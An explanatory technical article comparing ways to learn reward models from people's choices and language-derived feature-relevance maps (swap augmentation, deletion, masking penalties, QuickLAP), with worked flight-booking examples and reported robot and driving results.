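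If stops and price vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and the traveller always picks the better flight, 29% of the new labels are false. The learned reward then gives price no weight and ranks the wrong flight higher in 15% of random pairs. If price matters as much as stops, half of the new labels are false and the learned reward ranks 25% of pairs wrongly.

A developer could easily miss this, because testing the reward on augmented comparisons doesn't reveal it. In the example, the true reward agrees with every original label but only 71% of the new ones, an average of 85%. The reward that ignores price also agrees with 85%. The two rewards score differently only when tested on the traveller's actual choices, where the true reward agrees with 100% and the other with 85%.

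A reward model can score well on real comparisons and still make a robot behave badly when the robot optimises it. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of flaw in people's judgements, one of which was flipping 10% of the labels at random. The reward models still did well on unseen comparisons, but the robots performed much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

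### Why more comparisons don't repair an omission

Unlike random labeling mistakes, which tend to average out as data accumulate, the false labels from an omission persist because every new comparison adds its own swapped copies. If the map always omits price, the best-fitting price weight stays at zero no matter how many comparisons there are.

The flight task suggests how low this ceiling can be. Lin and colleagues gave an oracle the exact values of four weights, and it was right 64.7% of the time. It treated all values of the other four weights as equally likely. Those values average zero, so the oracle ranked flights exactly as a reward with the other four weights fixed at zero would. A learner whose map covers only four random features would therefore level off at around 65%, while one that used ordinary comparisons could keep improving. The ceiling would be somewhat higher with real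 users, because they tend to name the features with the most extreme weights.

An incomplete map may still help early on, when the learner has too few comparisons to reach the ceiling anyway. A developer who suspects omissions could use swaps for the first few dozen choices and then drop the synthetic data.

A parser that makes occasional mistakes does less harm than one that always makes the same mistake. Suppose each comparison comes with its own description and the parser omits price from a random share f of them. A comparison with a correct map pulls the price weight towards its true value. One with an omission adds two versions, which together pull it towards zero. When the differences in reward are small, the learned weight is approximately:

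learned weight = true weight × (1 − f)/(1 + f)

If the parser omits price from a tenth of the comparisons, the learned weight on price is about 18% too small. If it omits price from half of them, the weight is two-thirds too small.

### Damage to other weights

An omission can also distort the weights of features that the map marks correctly. Suppose price has a weight of −1, stops have a weight of −0.5, and flights with fewer stops tend to cost more. The traveller chooses between a flight with stops of 0.2 and a price of 0.8, and one with stops of 0.8 and a price of 0.2. They take the second because the lower price outweighs the extra stops.

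If the map omits price, the program adds a comparison in which the flight with more stops is also more expensive, and still records that flight as the traveller's choice. The only pattern common to both comparisons is that the chosen flight has more stops, so training gives stops a positive weight. The traveller may have asked for "the fewest number of stops", but the map can't prevent this because it doesn't store whether more or fewer stops are better.

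Tien and colleagues found a similar effect when they hid information about the food from the reward model in their feeding task. The robot then fed the patient in 4% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had the information. The 97.3% figure comes from different training runs than the 60% success rate. The reward model without the information gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and it also rewarded a joint angle and two motor commands that did not affect the true reward. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

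When Tien and colleagues trained the robot on the true reward, it succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food, so the failure came from the learned reward. Hiding a feature from a neural network differs from swapping the feature's values, but the two have nearly the same effect on a linear reward whose weights all start at zero. The hidden feature's weight stays at zero, and the other weights have to account for choices that the feature influenced.

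### What answers about single features can restore

Peng and colleagues' full method includes questions about single features, which can partly offset an omission. If price is omitted, an answer about price pushes its weight below zero, while the swapped prices pull it back toward zero. But such answers show only the direction of a preference, so they can't restore the correct size of the weight.

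The worked example shows how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose the weight on stops is fixed at its true value of −1, and the comparison loss and feature loss count equally. If the program averages the loss over the two versions of the comparison, the learned price weight is −1.57, about three times its true size. Now suppose the flights also differ in three features that really are irrelevant. If all 16 versions count in full against a single answer about price, the learned price weight is −0.17, a third of its true size.

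The structure of the reward model may weaken the offset further. In Peng and colleagues' formulation, the feature loss applies to each predictor's score before the final layer combines the scores. Training could therefore produce a price predictor that correctly favours low prices and a final layer that gives that predictor no weight. The answers about price would then have no effect on how the model ranks flights.

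A researcher could measure how much the feature answers help by deleting one relevant feature from each oracle map, then training with and without those answers.

### What a false inclusion costs

Wrongly marking a feature 1 creates no false labels. It only stops the program from swapping that feature, which halves the number of versions made from any comparison where the feature differs. In the first example, wrongly marking Delta 1 would leave eight of the 16 versions.

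The loss is smaller than that suggests, because swapping Delta only teaches the model that Delta's weight is zero. Without the swaps, the model has to learn this from the traveller's choices. Delta has five possible weights in the flight task, so finding the right one takes two or three extra comparisons at best. Given enough choices in which the airline varies independently of everything else, the weight approaches zero without any information from the map.

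A program can correct a false inclusion only if a 1 in the feature map allows a weight to be non-zero without requiring it. If the program treats a 1 as proof of a non-zero weight, false inclusions become as permanent as omissions. False inclusions also do more harm if questions about single features force a traveller with no view on airlines to state one.

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) supports the view that unnecessary features can be nearly harmless. In one of its tests, a program infers another agent's reward from that agent's behaviour. Adding two or five features with a true weight of zero left the program's score between −128.40 and −129.45, well above a baseline of −153.21.

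Tien and colleagues' robot experiments are the main counterexample. In the reaching task, performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs to the reward model. Movements with fast-turning joints happened to score slightly higher in the training data, so the reward model gave higher rewards for speed, and the robot folded its arm and spun. This weak pattern did so much harm because the robot could reach speeds far beyond those in the data. A program that ranks existing flights can't create such extremes, so a small false weight on Delta would mostly affect choices between flights that otherwise score about the same.

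Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task because the misleading pattern involved the spoon's position, which is relevant. Even a perfect relevance map wouldn't have fixed this.

### Measured error rates

Hwang and colleagues measured parsing errors most directly. In Masked IRL, they compared GPT-4o's 19-entry maps with oracle maps for six simple preferences, such as staying away from the laptop. Clear instructions stated the whole preference, while ambiguous ones left out either the object, as in "Stay close", or the relation, as in "Table". GPT-5 used the demonstrations to rewrite the ambiguous instructions as clarified ones.

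False inclusions lower precision (the share of 1s that are correct), and omissions lower recall (the share of relevant entries marked 1). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall | Omissions per 100 relevant entries | False inclusions per 100 relevant entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 | 27 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 9 | 80 |
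| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 12 | 37 |

The errors with clear instructions were all false inclusions, which would reduce the amount of synthetic data from swap augmentation but would not create false labels. Ambiguous instructions produced far more false inclusions and also some omissions. If those omissions fell at random on 9% of comparisons, the formula above gives learned weights about a sixth too small. But a person may well use the same vague phrase every time, and GPT-4o may misparse it the same way each time. The feature could then disappear from the learned reward entirely.

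Recall is 0.028 lower after clarification than before, although Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improves all the measures. The drop is about the size of its standard error, so it may be due to chance. If the measured changes are accurate, clarification removes 43 false inclusions for every three omissions it adds. That is a good exchange when there are few comparisons. With plenty of comparisons, training under swap augmentation would correct most of the false inclusions but not the omissions, so clarification might bring no benefit. Hwang and colleagues use a different training method, which tolerates errors in the map better.

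These figures may not carry over to flights. The 19 entries are mostly raw coordinates, and deciding whether a robot's height matters for "Stay away from the laptop" differs from recognising that "affordable" refers to price. The perfect recall also comes from instructions that state everything the simulated person wants, which flight descriptions rarely do.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones should make fewer reading mistakes, though they can't recover preferences that a traveller never expressed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to decide which of eight features matter when a robot carries a cup or a kitchen utensil. It asks the model about each feature ten times and takes the majority answer, but doesn't report how often the answers were right. The model also uses a description of the task to judge what a typical person would want, so high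 accuracy would not show that it can interpret one traveller's remarks.

Their prompt instructs the model to answer 0 when it is unclear whether a feature would affect the robot's behaviour, which makes omissions more likely. Omissions are less risky in their method than they would be with swaps, because a 0 only makes a weight near zero more likely at the start, and the person's later choices can outweigh it. In some of their simulations, the program wrongly concluded that the person had neglected a feature and reset what it had learned about that feature's weight to zero. The robot's choices were worse at first but recovered as the person answered more questions.

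A parser for swap augmentation should instead mark a feature as relevant (1) when in doubt. With ten answers per feature, a program could assign 0 if all ten answers are "irrelevant" and 1 otherwise.

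## Deleting masked features or penalising their influence

Instead of swapping values, a learner can delete every feature that the relevance map marks 0 before the reward model scores an option. It can also keep all the features and penalise the model whenever its score depends on one marked 0. If the map wrongly marks a relevant feature 0, deletion prevents the model from using it, but with a penalty the model can still learn from the person's choices that the feature matters.

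### Deletion

Deletion multiplies each feature by its entry in the map. For a linear reward, this gives:

r(x) = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢxᵢ

Here mᵢ is the map's entry for feature i. If the entry for price is 0, price adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight. However often the traveller picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, the model still scores both the same. Training can't correct the weight, because changing it has no effect on the loss.

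The model also needs a feature map each time it scores something, so parsing errors can do damage both in training and when the system makes a recommendation.

Deletion is riskier when the entries are raw measurements, as in Masked IRL, the robot-arm method of Hwang and colleagues. The horizontal distance between the robot's gripper and a laptop depends on the x and y positions of both. If the map leaves out the laptop's x position, the other three values aren't enough to calculate the distance. Zero can also be a real position in the robot's coordinates, in which case a neural network receives the same input for a deleted entry as for an object at that position.

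Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, developed an earlier method of this kind for features that matter only in some situations. In their driving example, a car slowing down in the next lane usually has little bearing on whether to brake, but at a pedestrian crossing it may mean that someone is stepping out. Their program predicts which features matter in the current situation, then sets the others to zero or adds noise to them, both in training and in use, so that the model can't rely on them. For a simplified problem with two situations, they proved that accuracy is at least how often the program picks the right features multiplied by how often the model is right when it has them. If these are 90% and 95%, accuracy is at least 85.5%.

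### Masked IRL's penalty

Hwang and colleagues chose a penalty for Masked IRL because deletion is so sensitive to errors in the map. Their reward model scores a state s, which consists of 19 numbers describing the scene at one moment of a path, given an instruction ℓ. The masking loss is:

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

The program adds a random number between 0 and 1 to entry j of a state from a demonstrated path to produce the altered state s⁽ʲ⁾. It scores both versions and records the difference. The factor 1 − mⱼ keeps only the differences for entries marked 0. The program sums these over all entries and all states in the path, and E is the average over the demonstrations with their instructions and maps.

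Training minimises this loss together with L_IRL, the ordinary loss for making the demonstrated paths probable:

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the model receives the instruction as an input, it can learn which entries to ignore for each instruction. Hwang and colleagues explain on their project page that the model therefore needs no map after training.

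With a linear reward, adding ε to feature j changes the score by |wⱼ|ε, which averages 0.5|wⱼ|. The penalty on each state is therefore half the sum of the absolute weights of the features marked 0. The lasso, a standard statistical method for selecting a few relevant variables, uses the same kind of penalty but applies it to every feature. An earlier workshop paper, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu), defines the penalty with the square of the change. Squaring shrinks weights but doesn't set them exactly to zero, while the absolute value does if the evidence for a weight is weak enough.

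The strength of the penalty also depends on a feature's units. If the price scale from 0 to 1 covers $400, the noise changes a price by up to $400. If the program stored prices in dollars, the same noise would change them by at most $1, and the penalty on price would be 400 times weaker. A developer should put all features on a similar scale first.

Penalising a model for relying on the wrong inputs is an older idea than these papers. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. They preferred this to removing the inputs because even masks that people make may be imprecise. In one test, they added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. Its shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network's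 test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on images without the squares. Penalising reliance on the squares overcame the problem.

### How the strength changes the result

Suppose a traveller's true reward is −stops − price, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1, and the parser wrongly marks price 0. The two flights differ only in stops in half of the comparisons, and only in price, by the full length of the scale, in the other half. In the price comparisons, the traveller picks the cheaper flight 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

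Suppose also that the program averages both the comparison loss and the penalty over the data. The weight on stops is then −1 for any λ, since the penalty doesn't affect it. The best price weight satisfies this equation until the right-hand side falls to 0.5, after which the weight is zero:

σ(−w_price) = 0.73 − λ

Raising λ by 0.1 therefore has the same effect on the learned weight as if the traveller had picked the cheaper flight 10 percentage points less often.

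The 0 is correct for the table's second traveller, who doesn't care about price but happened to pick the cheaper flight in 60% of a small number of comparisons.

| λ | Price weight if price matters (true weight −1) | Price weight if price doesn't matter (true weight 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| 0.05 | −0.76 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 0, the map has no effect, and the learner treats the second traveller's chance pattern as a preference. Above about 0.23, the result is the same as deleting the masked features. At 0.1, the penalty removes the chance pattern but keeps only about half of the first traveller's real preference. No single value gives the right answer for both travellers.

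Ross and colleagues saw a similar gradual shift in a neural network. They made small images that the network could classify by either their corners or their top row. Without a penalty, it always learned to use the corners. As they strengthened the penalty on the corners, the network shifted to the top row, and over a wide range of strengths it used both.

In the flight example, collecting more data doesn't weaken the map's influence. The price weight at λ = 0.1 depends on the 73%, not on the number of comparisons, so it is −0.54 after a hundred comparisons or ten thousand. With λ fixed, only a strong pattern in the choices can override the map. For a weak pattern to override it eventually, λ has to shrink as comparisons accumulate.

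It isn't clear whether this happens in Masked IRL. Its published formulas sum the ordinary loss over all demonstrations but average the penalty, so the penalty would count for less as the number of demonstrations grows. The training algorithm in the workshop paper averages both, which would keep their relative weight fixed.

### Choosing the strength

Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot. Their losses add up rewards over whole paths, so these values can't be compared with those in the table. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary loss. This keeps either term from dominating the other, but it doesn't account for how good the map is.

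A developer could instead let the data decide. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, do this for predictions from medical data with very large numbers of variables. A language model gives each variable its own penalty, and the lasso loss becomes:

loss = ½ Σₙ (yₙ − prediction)² + λ Σⱼ vⱼ^η |βⱼ|

Here yₙ is the outcome for patient n, βⱼ is the weight of variable j, and vⱼ is the penalty from the language model. The exponent η controls how much the method relies on the language model. At η = 0, every variable has the same penalty, as in the ordinary lasso. The program tests several values of η on data held back from training and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues say that the method can therefore never do worse than the ordinary lasso.

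That guarantee covers only the error on the held-back data, which can be misleading when the dataset is small. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which 20 mattered, and 100 or 250 observations. They gave each variable an importance score from 1 to 5 and varied how well the scores matched the truth. With poor or mediocre scores, the error in the estimated weights was up to 1.64 times the ordinary lasso's.

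In one of these tests, with mediocre scores and 100 observations, the method never selected a relevant variable that had the lowest score, so a soft penalty can act like deletion. In this version, the penalty is the score raised to the power −η, so at η = 5 a variable with a score of 1 is penalised 3,125 times as heavily as one with a score of 5.

Skinner and colleagues' own method starts with a 50% probability that the scores are useless and spreads the rest over ten levels of reliance on them. It then updates these probabilities as it fits the data. With random scores, it did almost exactly as well as the same method without scores. With good scores and 100 observations, it cut the error to about a quarter. The researchers also tried it on hospital records, using scores from GPT-5.2 to predict a sign of kidney injury after heart surgery. For one group of patients, they tested 25 sets of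 scores from five prompts, and a version of the method predicted better with 24 of the sets than it did without scores.

A flight system could likewise try several values of λ, including 0, and compare them on held-out real choices rather than swapped ones. With only ten or twenty choices from one traveller, the comparison would be noisy, so choosing λ from many travellers' data would be safer.

### The handover experiment

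In the simulated test of Masked IRL, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a person and a laptop. The reward depends on five features of the path: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every weight is 0. The reward model isn't given these features and must learn them from the 19 numbers in the state.

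Hwang and colleagues compared five ways of training the model:

| Method | Source of the maps | Use of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | None | None |
| Deletion, oracle maps | True preference | Sets entries marked 0 to zero |
| Deletion, model-made maps | GPT-4o | Sets entries marked 0 to zero |
| Penalty, oracle maps | True preference | Adds the masking loss |
| Penalty, model-made maps | GPT-4o | Adds the masking loss |

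All five methods receive the instruction as an input, so the language-only baseline shows what the words contribute without a map. The researchers trained one model per method on 40 preferences, then briefly trained it further on 30 new ones, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured the win rate, or how often the learned reward picks the better of two unseen paths (50% by chance).

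The penalty matched or beat the language-only baseline throughout, with either kind of map, and its win rate was up to 15% higher. To do as well as the penalty, the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and deletion needed up to 33% more. The penalty generalised well from only five demonstrations per preference.

Deletion also beat the baseline when it had oracle maps. With GPT-4o's maps it did poorly, and its disadvantage grew with the number of demonstrations. Omissions in the maps would produce this pattern, since extra demonstrations can't teach a model about entries it never receives.

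It is odd, though, that GPT-4o's maps omitted enough to cause this, since GPT-4o omitted nothing in the separate accuracy test described earlier when the instructions were clear. That test covered only six preferences, each about a single distance. The maps may have been worse for preferences that combine several features or involve the mug's angle, which depends on the rotation entries. Hwang and colleagues also attribute the poor results to relevant entries that the maps wrongly removed, but they don't report error rates for these harder preferences.

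The penalty may be resilient partly because a single network learned all 40 preferences in the experiment. If the map for one instruction omitted the laptop, the network could still learn about the laptop from other instructions. A reward model for one traveller can't compensate in this way if the parser always omits the same feature.

The workshop paper also tests a separate model for each preference, using a simpler state of nine numbers. The penalty improved the win rate most when only one feature mattered, and the gain shrank as more features mattered. Swap augmentation showed the same pattern in the mushroom simulations, and a penalty would also help little with a typical flight reward.

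### The real robot

For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, with two demonstrations per preference in each of 12 object arrangements. These demonstrations were noisier than simulated ones because the experts couldn't follow each preference perfectly.

The main measure was regret. The program chose the path with the highest learned reward from a fixed set, and regret is how far that path's true reward falls below the highest true reward in the set. This resembles flight booking, where the system also chooses from a list.

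On preferences that were not in the training data, the penalty's average regret was 59.4% lower than the language-only baseline's with oracle (perfect) maps, and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's maps. GPT-4o's maps therefore gave about three-quarters of the benefit of oracle maps. Replacing them with oracle maps would cut the remaining regret by about a quarter, from 55.2% to 40.6% of the baseline's. Better parsing alone wouldn't remove the rest, which has other causes, such as imperfect demonstrations or the difficulty of generalising to new preferences.

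This gap measures the harm from parsing errors when masked features are penalised, and the harm could be greater if those features were deleted. It does not include harm from details the speaker leaves out, because the instructions described the whole preference.

Hwang and colleagues also added noise to the irrelevant entries and measured how much the learned reward varied. The reward varied much less with the penalty than with deletion or the baseline. This confirms that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the reward is better, because the penalty trains the model to do well on almost exactly this measure.

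MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes the arm using the method to wipe a table and hand over a bag of chips, in addition to the mug task.

### Comparison with swap augmentation

Nobody has tested all three methods on the same task. Peng and colleagues didn't try deletion or a penalty, and Hwang and colleagues didn't try swaps. But the flight example with stops and price shows how the methods differ when the reward is linear. The table gives the price weight each method learns, which should be −1, when the parser omits price from every map and when it omits price from a random tenth of the maps.

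| Method | Price always omitted | Price omitted a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | −1.00 |
| Swap augmentation | 0 | −0.80 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.95 |

If the parser always omits price, swap augmentation does the same damage as deletion. If it omits price only occasionally, deletion wastes the comparisons with a wrong map but learns the correct weight from the others, whereas swap augmentation adds false labels that pull the weight towards zero. Deletion looks best in the last column, but it would still ignore price in a new recommendation whenever the parser omitted price from that recommendation's map.

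*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) theoretically compares two ways of using altered training examples. One adds them to the data with their original labels, as swap augmentation does. The other penalises the model for giving different outputs for the original and altered versions. The analysis is of linear regression, where the labels are numbers instead of choices.

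When the alterations don't change the true label, an infinitely strong penalty has an expected error of (d − k)σ²/N. Here d is the number of features, k is the number of directions that the alterations vary, σ² is the noise in the labels and N is the number of original examples. Training on altered copies gives the same error or a larger one, depending on the alterations. With a complete set of swaps, the two errors would be equal, because the swaps already set the weights of the unmentioned features to zero.

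The penalty has a clearer advantage when the alterations change the true label, as they do after an omission. With the best λ for the amount of data, the penalty's error shrinks to zero as N grows. But training on the copies leaves an error at least as large as the average squared change in the true label. This fits the flight example, where a finite penalty preserves some of the price weight while swaps remove it entirely.

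The advantage depends on a good choice of λ. Yang and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 10,000 labelled photographs. Training on altered copies gave an accuracy of 69.4%. The penalty gave 70.6% at λ = 5, but only 68.6% at λ = 1 and 68.7% at λ = 20. When they applied ten alterations in a row to each photograph, which can change what it appears to show, the penalty at λ = 10 gave 69.0% and training on the copies gave 69.7%.

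Swap augmentation has no strength parameter to set, and it uses only values that the traveller saw. The penalty's noise can produce options that don't exist, such as a flight that is 60% Delta. But the penalty works with single demonstrations, while swaps need pairs of options. The penalty also takes less computation when many features are irrelevant. With ten features marked 0, one comparison can have 1,024 swapped versions, including the original, while the penalty needs only ten altered versions of each option.

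## Interpreting vague descriptions with behaviour and questions

A penalty limits the damage from a wrong relevance map, but a parser that receives only the words "Stay away" is unlikely to produce a correct one, because the phrase doesn't name the feature to avoid. If a robot arm is working at a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it, the speaker could mean the table, the laptop or the person. The speaker's actions at the time often show which one they mean. Someone who has just guided the arm around the laptop, for example, probably means the laptop. Three robotics systems give a language model this kind of evidence, and one of them can also ask the speaker what they mean.

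### Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path

In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues add a step before the language model fills in the map. GPT-5 receives the vague instruction, a description of the scene and two paths, each written as 19 numbers at each of 21 moments. One path is the person's demonstration, and the other is the shortest path between the same two points, which represents what the robot would do with no preference to follow. GPT-5 then rewrites the instruction so that it explains the difference between the paths. If the demonstration passes farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If the instruction is only "Table" and the demonstration passes close to the table, it becomes "Stay close to the table".

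Some paths fit two explanations. For example, an arm that rises high above the table and crosses over the laptop has moved away from both. The prompt gives a rule of thumb that height matters for a table and horizontal distance matters for a flat object like a laptop, so this person means the table. When a demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 may return two commands, and the program trains on both. This was rare, and GPT-5 returned an average of 1.12 commands per instruction.

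On the six simple preferences that Hwang and colleagues also used to test the maps, GPT-5's answers included the right command 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. Random guessing would be right about 42% of the time if both kinds of vague instruction were equally common, because "Stay away" has three possible objects and "Table" has two possible directions.

GPT-5 was still wrong in almost a quarter of cases, and a wrong rewrite may be worse than the original. "Stay away" is uninformative, but changing it to "Stay away from the person" when the path actually avoids the laptop teaches a false connection and puts the wrong object in the map. This may be why clarification corrected many false inclusions in the maps but no omissions.

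Clarified instructions nevertheless improved the learned rewards, raising the win rate of every method compared (the language-only baseline, deletion and the penalty) on preferences outside the training data. The penalty with clarified instructions did best. Its win rate was 21.4% higher than that of the baseline with vague instructions, a difference that combines the effects of the penalty and the clarification.

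Two details of the test favoured clarification. The researchers trained on the most accurate of the five rounds, but a developer without the answers could not tell which round that was. At test time, they also gave the clarified instructions to the models trained on them, while the other models received the vague ones. A model that receives only "Stay away" must give a path the same score whatever the speaker wants to avoid, so it can't be right about all three objects. A robot in use would receive a clarified instruction only if the person had also supplied a demonstration to clarify it.

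### Combining a remark with a correction

QuickLAP (Abi Nader et al., Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) uses a driver's brief correction of a simulated car and the accompanying explanation, instead of a full demonstration. The program compares the driver's path with the car's planned path, and Δᵢ is the resulting change in feature i.

A correction alone is ambiguous because it changes several features at once. Steering away from a traffic cone also takes the car off the centre of its lane, and perhaps closer to a puddle. The simplest learner adds Δᵢ to every weight, so it concludes that the driver wants distance from cones and also dislikes the centre of the lane. QuickLAP uses GPT-4o to turn the remark into three numbers for each feature:

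- r is the entry in the relevance map, 1 if the remark concerns the feature and 0 if not. (The letter doesn't stand for the reward here.)
- μ is the shift, a proposed change in the feature's weight.
- m is the confidence, from 0 to 1, with which the remark specifies that change.

"Stay away from the cones" should produce a single 1 with a large shift and high confidence. If someone shouts "Stay away!" when both a cone and a puddle are nearby, the result should be two 1s with smaller shifts and moderate confidence.

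QuickLAP treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change that would take the current weight to the true one. The noise is Gaussian, with a variance v that shrinks as confidence grows:

v = k²(1 − m)² / (m + 0.001)²

The constant k is 1.2 in the published settings. The map controls something else, which is how freely the weight can move. Before taking the correction or the shift into account, the program assumes that the new weight follows a Gaussian centred on the current one, with variance s:

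s = r + 0.000001

In QuickLAP, a 1 lets a feature's weight change, and a 0 keeps it almost fixed. This is a weaker effect than under swap augmentation, where a 0 pulls the weight towards zero. If the parser omits a feature in QuickLAP, the car fails to learn about it from that correction but keeps what it had learned before.

Let d be the change in a feature's weight. The program chooses the d that maximises the sum of three terms, which come from the correction, the map and the shift:

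Δd − d²/(2s) − (μ − d)²/(2v)

The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the correction. The second penalises moving far from the current weight, and the third penalises departing from μ. At the maximum the slope is zero, so Δ − d/s + (μ − d)/v = 0. Solving for d gives the update:

d = (vΔ + μ) / (v/s + 1)

When r is 1, s is nearly 1 and the update is a weighted average of Δ and μ. The shift has weight 1/(v + 1) and the correction has the remaining weight.

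GPT-4o sees the feature changes when it proposes μ, so the formula is not quite right to treat Δ and μ as separate pieces of evidence. It counts the correction twice, once directly and once through the shift.

### High confidence, low confidence and a conflict

Suppose a driver steers away from a cone, which raises the cone feature by 0.4, and GPT-4o proposes a shift of 2. The table shows how much the cone's weight changes at different levels of confidence when the map marks the cone 1 and when it marks the cone 0.

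| Confidence m | Variance v | Change in weight if r = 1 | Change in weight if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 114 | 0.41 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.06 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 1.97 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.00015 | 2.00 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With r = 1, the program relies almost entirely on the correction when confidence is low, moving the weight by about 0.4, and almost entirely on the remark when confidence is high. With r = 0, the weight hardly moves until m reaches 1. The variance is then zero, so the program treats the shift as exact and applies all of it, whatever the map contains. The change is abrupt, as the weight would move by 0.82 at a confidence of 0.999.

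GPT-4o can produce this conflict because the map and the shift come from separate calls. In the paper's formula the second call receives the map, but the published prompt for that call doesn't include it. The conflict is harmless if the second call returns μ = 0 with certainty for an irrelevant feature, because the weight doesn't change. If the first call omitted a feature that matters, a confident shift corrects the mistake. The conflict does harm when the map rightly excludes a side effect, such as the car's position in its lane, and the second call confidently proposes a new weight for it.

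The program limits the harm by capping μ at five times the size of Δ, so a remark can't change the weight of a feature that the correction didn't change. But the cap allows the largest shifts for the features that changed most, and a driver most needs the map to work when a side effect is large.

Abi Nader and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1. Multiplying μ by the map entry would remove the problem, but also the accidental repairs. Capping m at 0.99 would nearly remove the problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which covers a robot choosing between possible actions, uses a similar precaution. Its prompt requires the language model to give each action a likelihood strictly between 0 and 1.

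### Results in simulation

In the driving tests, a simulated driver corrected the car up to four times as it came too close to a cone, using one of the six remarks mentioned earlier. The table gives the error after four corrections. The error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights after both sets are scaled to the same length, so only the relative importance of the features affects it. The "Corrections and map" version uses r but neither μ nor m.

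| Scenario | Corrections alone | Corrections and map | QuickLAP | QuickLAP's reduction against corrections alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

Only the first two scenarios reach the reduction of over 70% reported in the paper's summary. The average error across all four falls by 59%, from 0.514 to 0.209. The 87% reduction is also uncertain, because QuickLAP's standard error in that scenario (0.109) is larger than the error itself.

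Results were weaker in the last two scenarios, possibly because the simulated driver intended every remark to be about a cone, although cars have the largest true weight there (50, against 40 for cones). Even if the program interpreted the remarks perfectly, it would learn nothing about cars from them.

The map alone accounts for a little under half of the average improvement. It can keep side effects out of the update, but it can't increase the correction's effect on the feature that matters. A shift of up to five times the size of Δ can do that. In a second simulated task, where a robot arm carries an object around an obstacle, the map barely reduced the error, which was 0.102 with corrections alone, 0.100 with the map and 0.044 with QuickLAP.

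Vague remarks were useful, but more specific ones helped more. The average error in the driving tests was 0.167 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 for "Be careful". The version with only the map had nearly the same error for all six remarks, so most of this difference must come from the shifts and confidences.

GPT-4o needs information about what the correction changed to interpret vague remarks. Removing this information from the prompts raised the error in both the robot-arm task and the driving tests. It is less clear whether the update formula also needs the correction. Abi Nader and colleagues tested a "language only" version that leaves Δ out of the formula but keeps it in the prompts, and in simulation it did about as well as the full system. Its error in the four-lane scenario was 0.202, compared with 0.206 for the full system.

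### Results with people

The full system did better than the language-only version when Abi Nader and colleagues tested them with real people. Fifteen non-experts drove with a steering wheel and pedals, each using three versions of the system in random order. For each version, they watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, corrected the car while speaking, and then watched what it had learned.

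| Measure | Corrections alone | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned behaviour | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understood what the person wanted (7-point scale) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Easy to use (7-point scale) | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). The three methods did not differ significantly in ease of use, and all were rated poorly on it.

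Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the weak language-only result to how people talk. The simulated remarks all referred, more or less clearly, to one of the six features, but participants often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of them. Such instructions give GPT-4o little basis for a shift, and a system that leaves the correction out of its formula has nothing else to learn from. One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle. Using the remark together with the correction prevented a wrong update, but a single incident doesn't show how the system handles contradictions in general.

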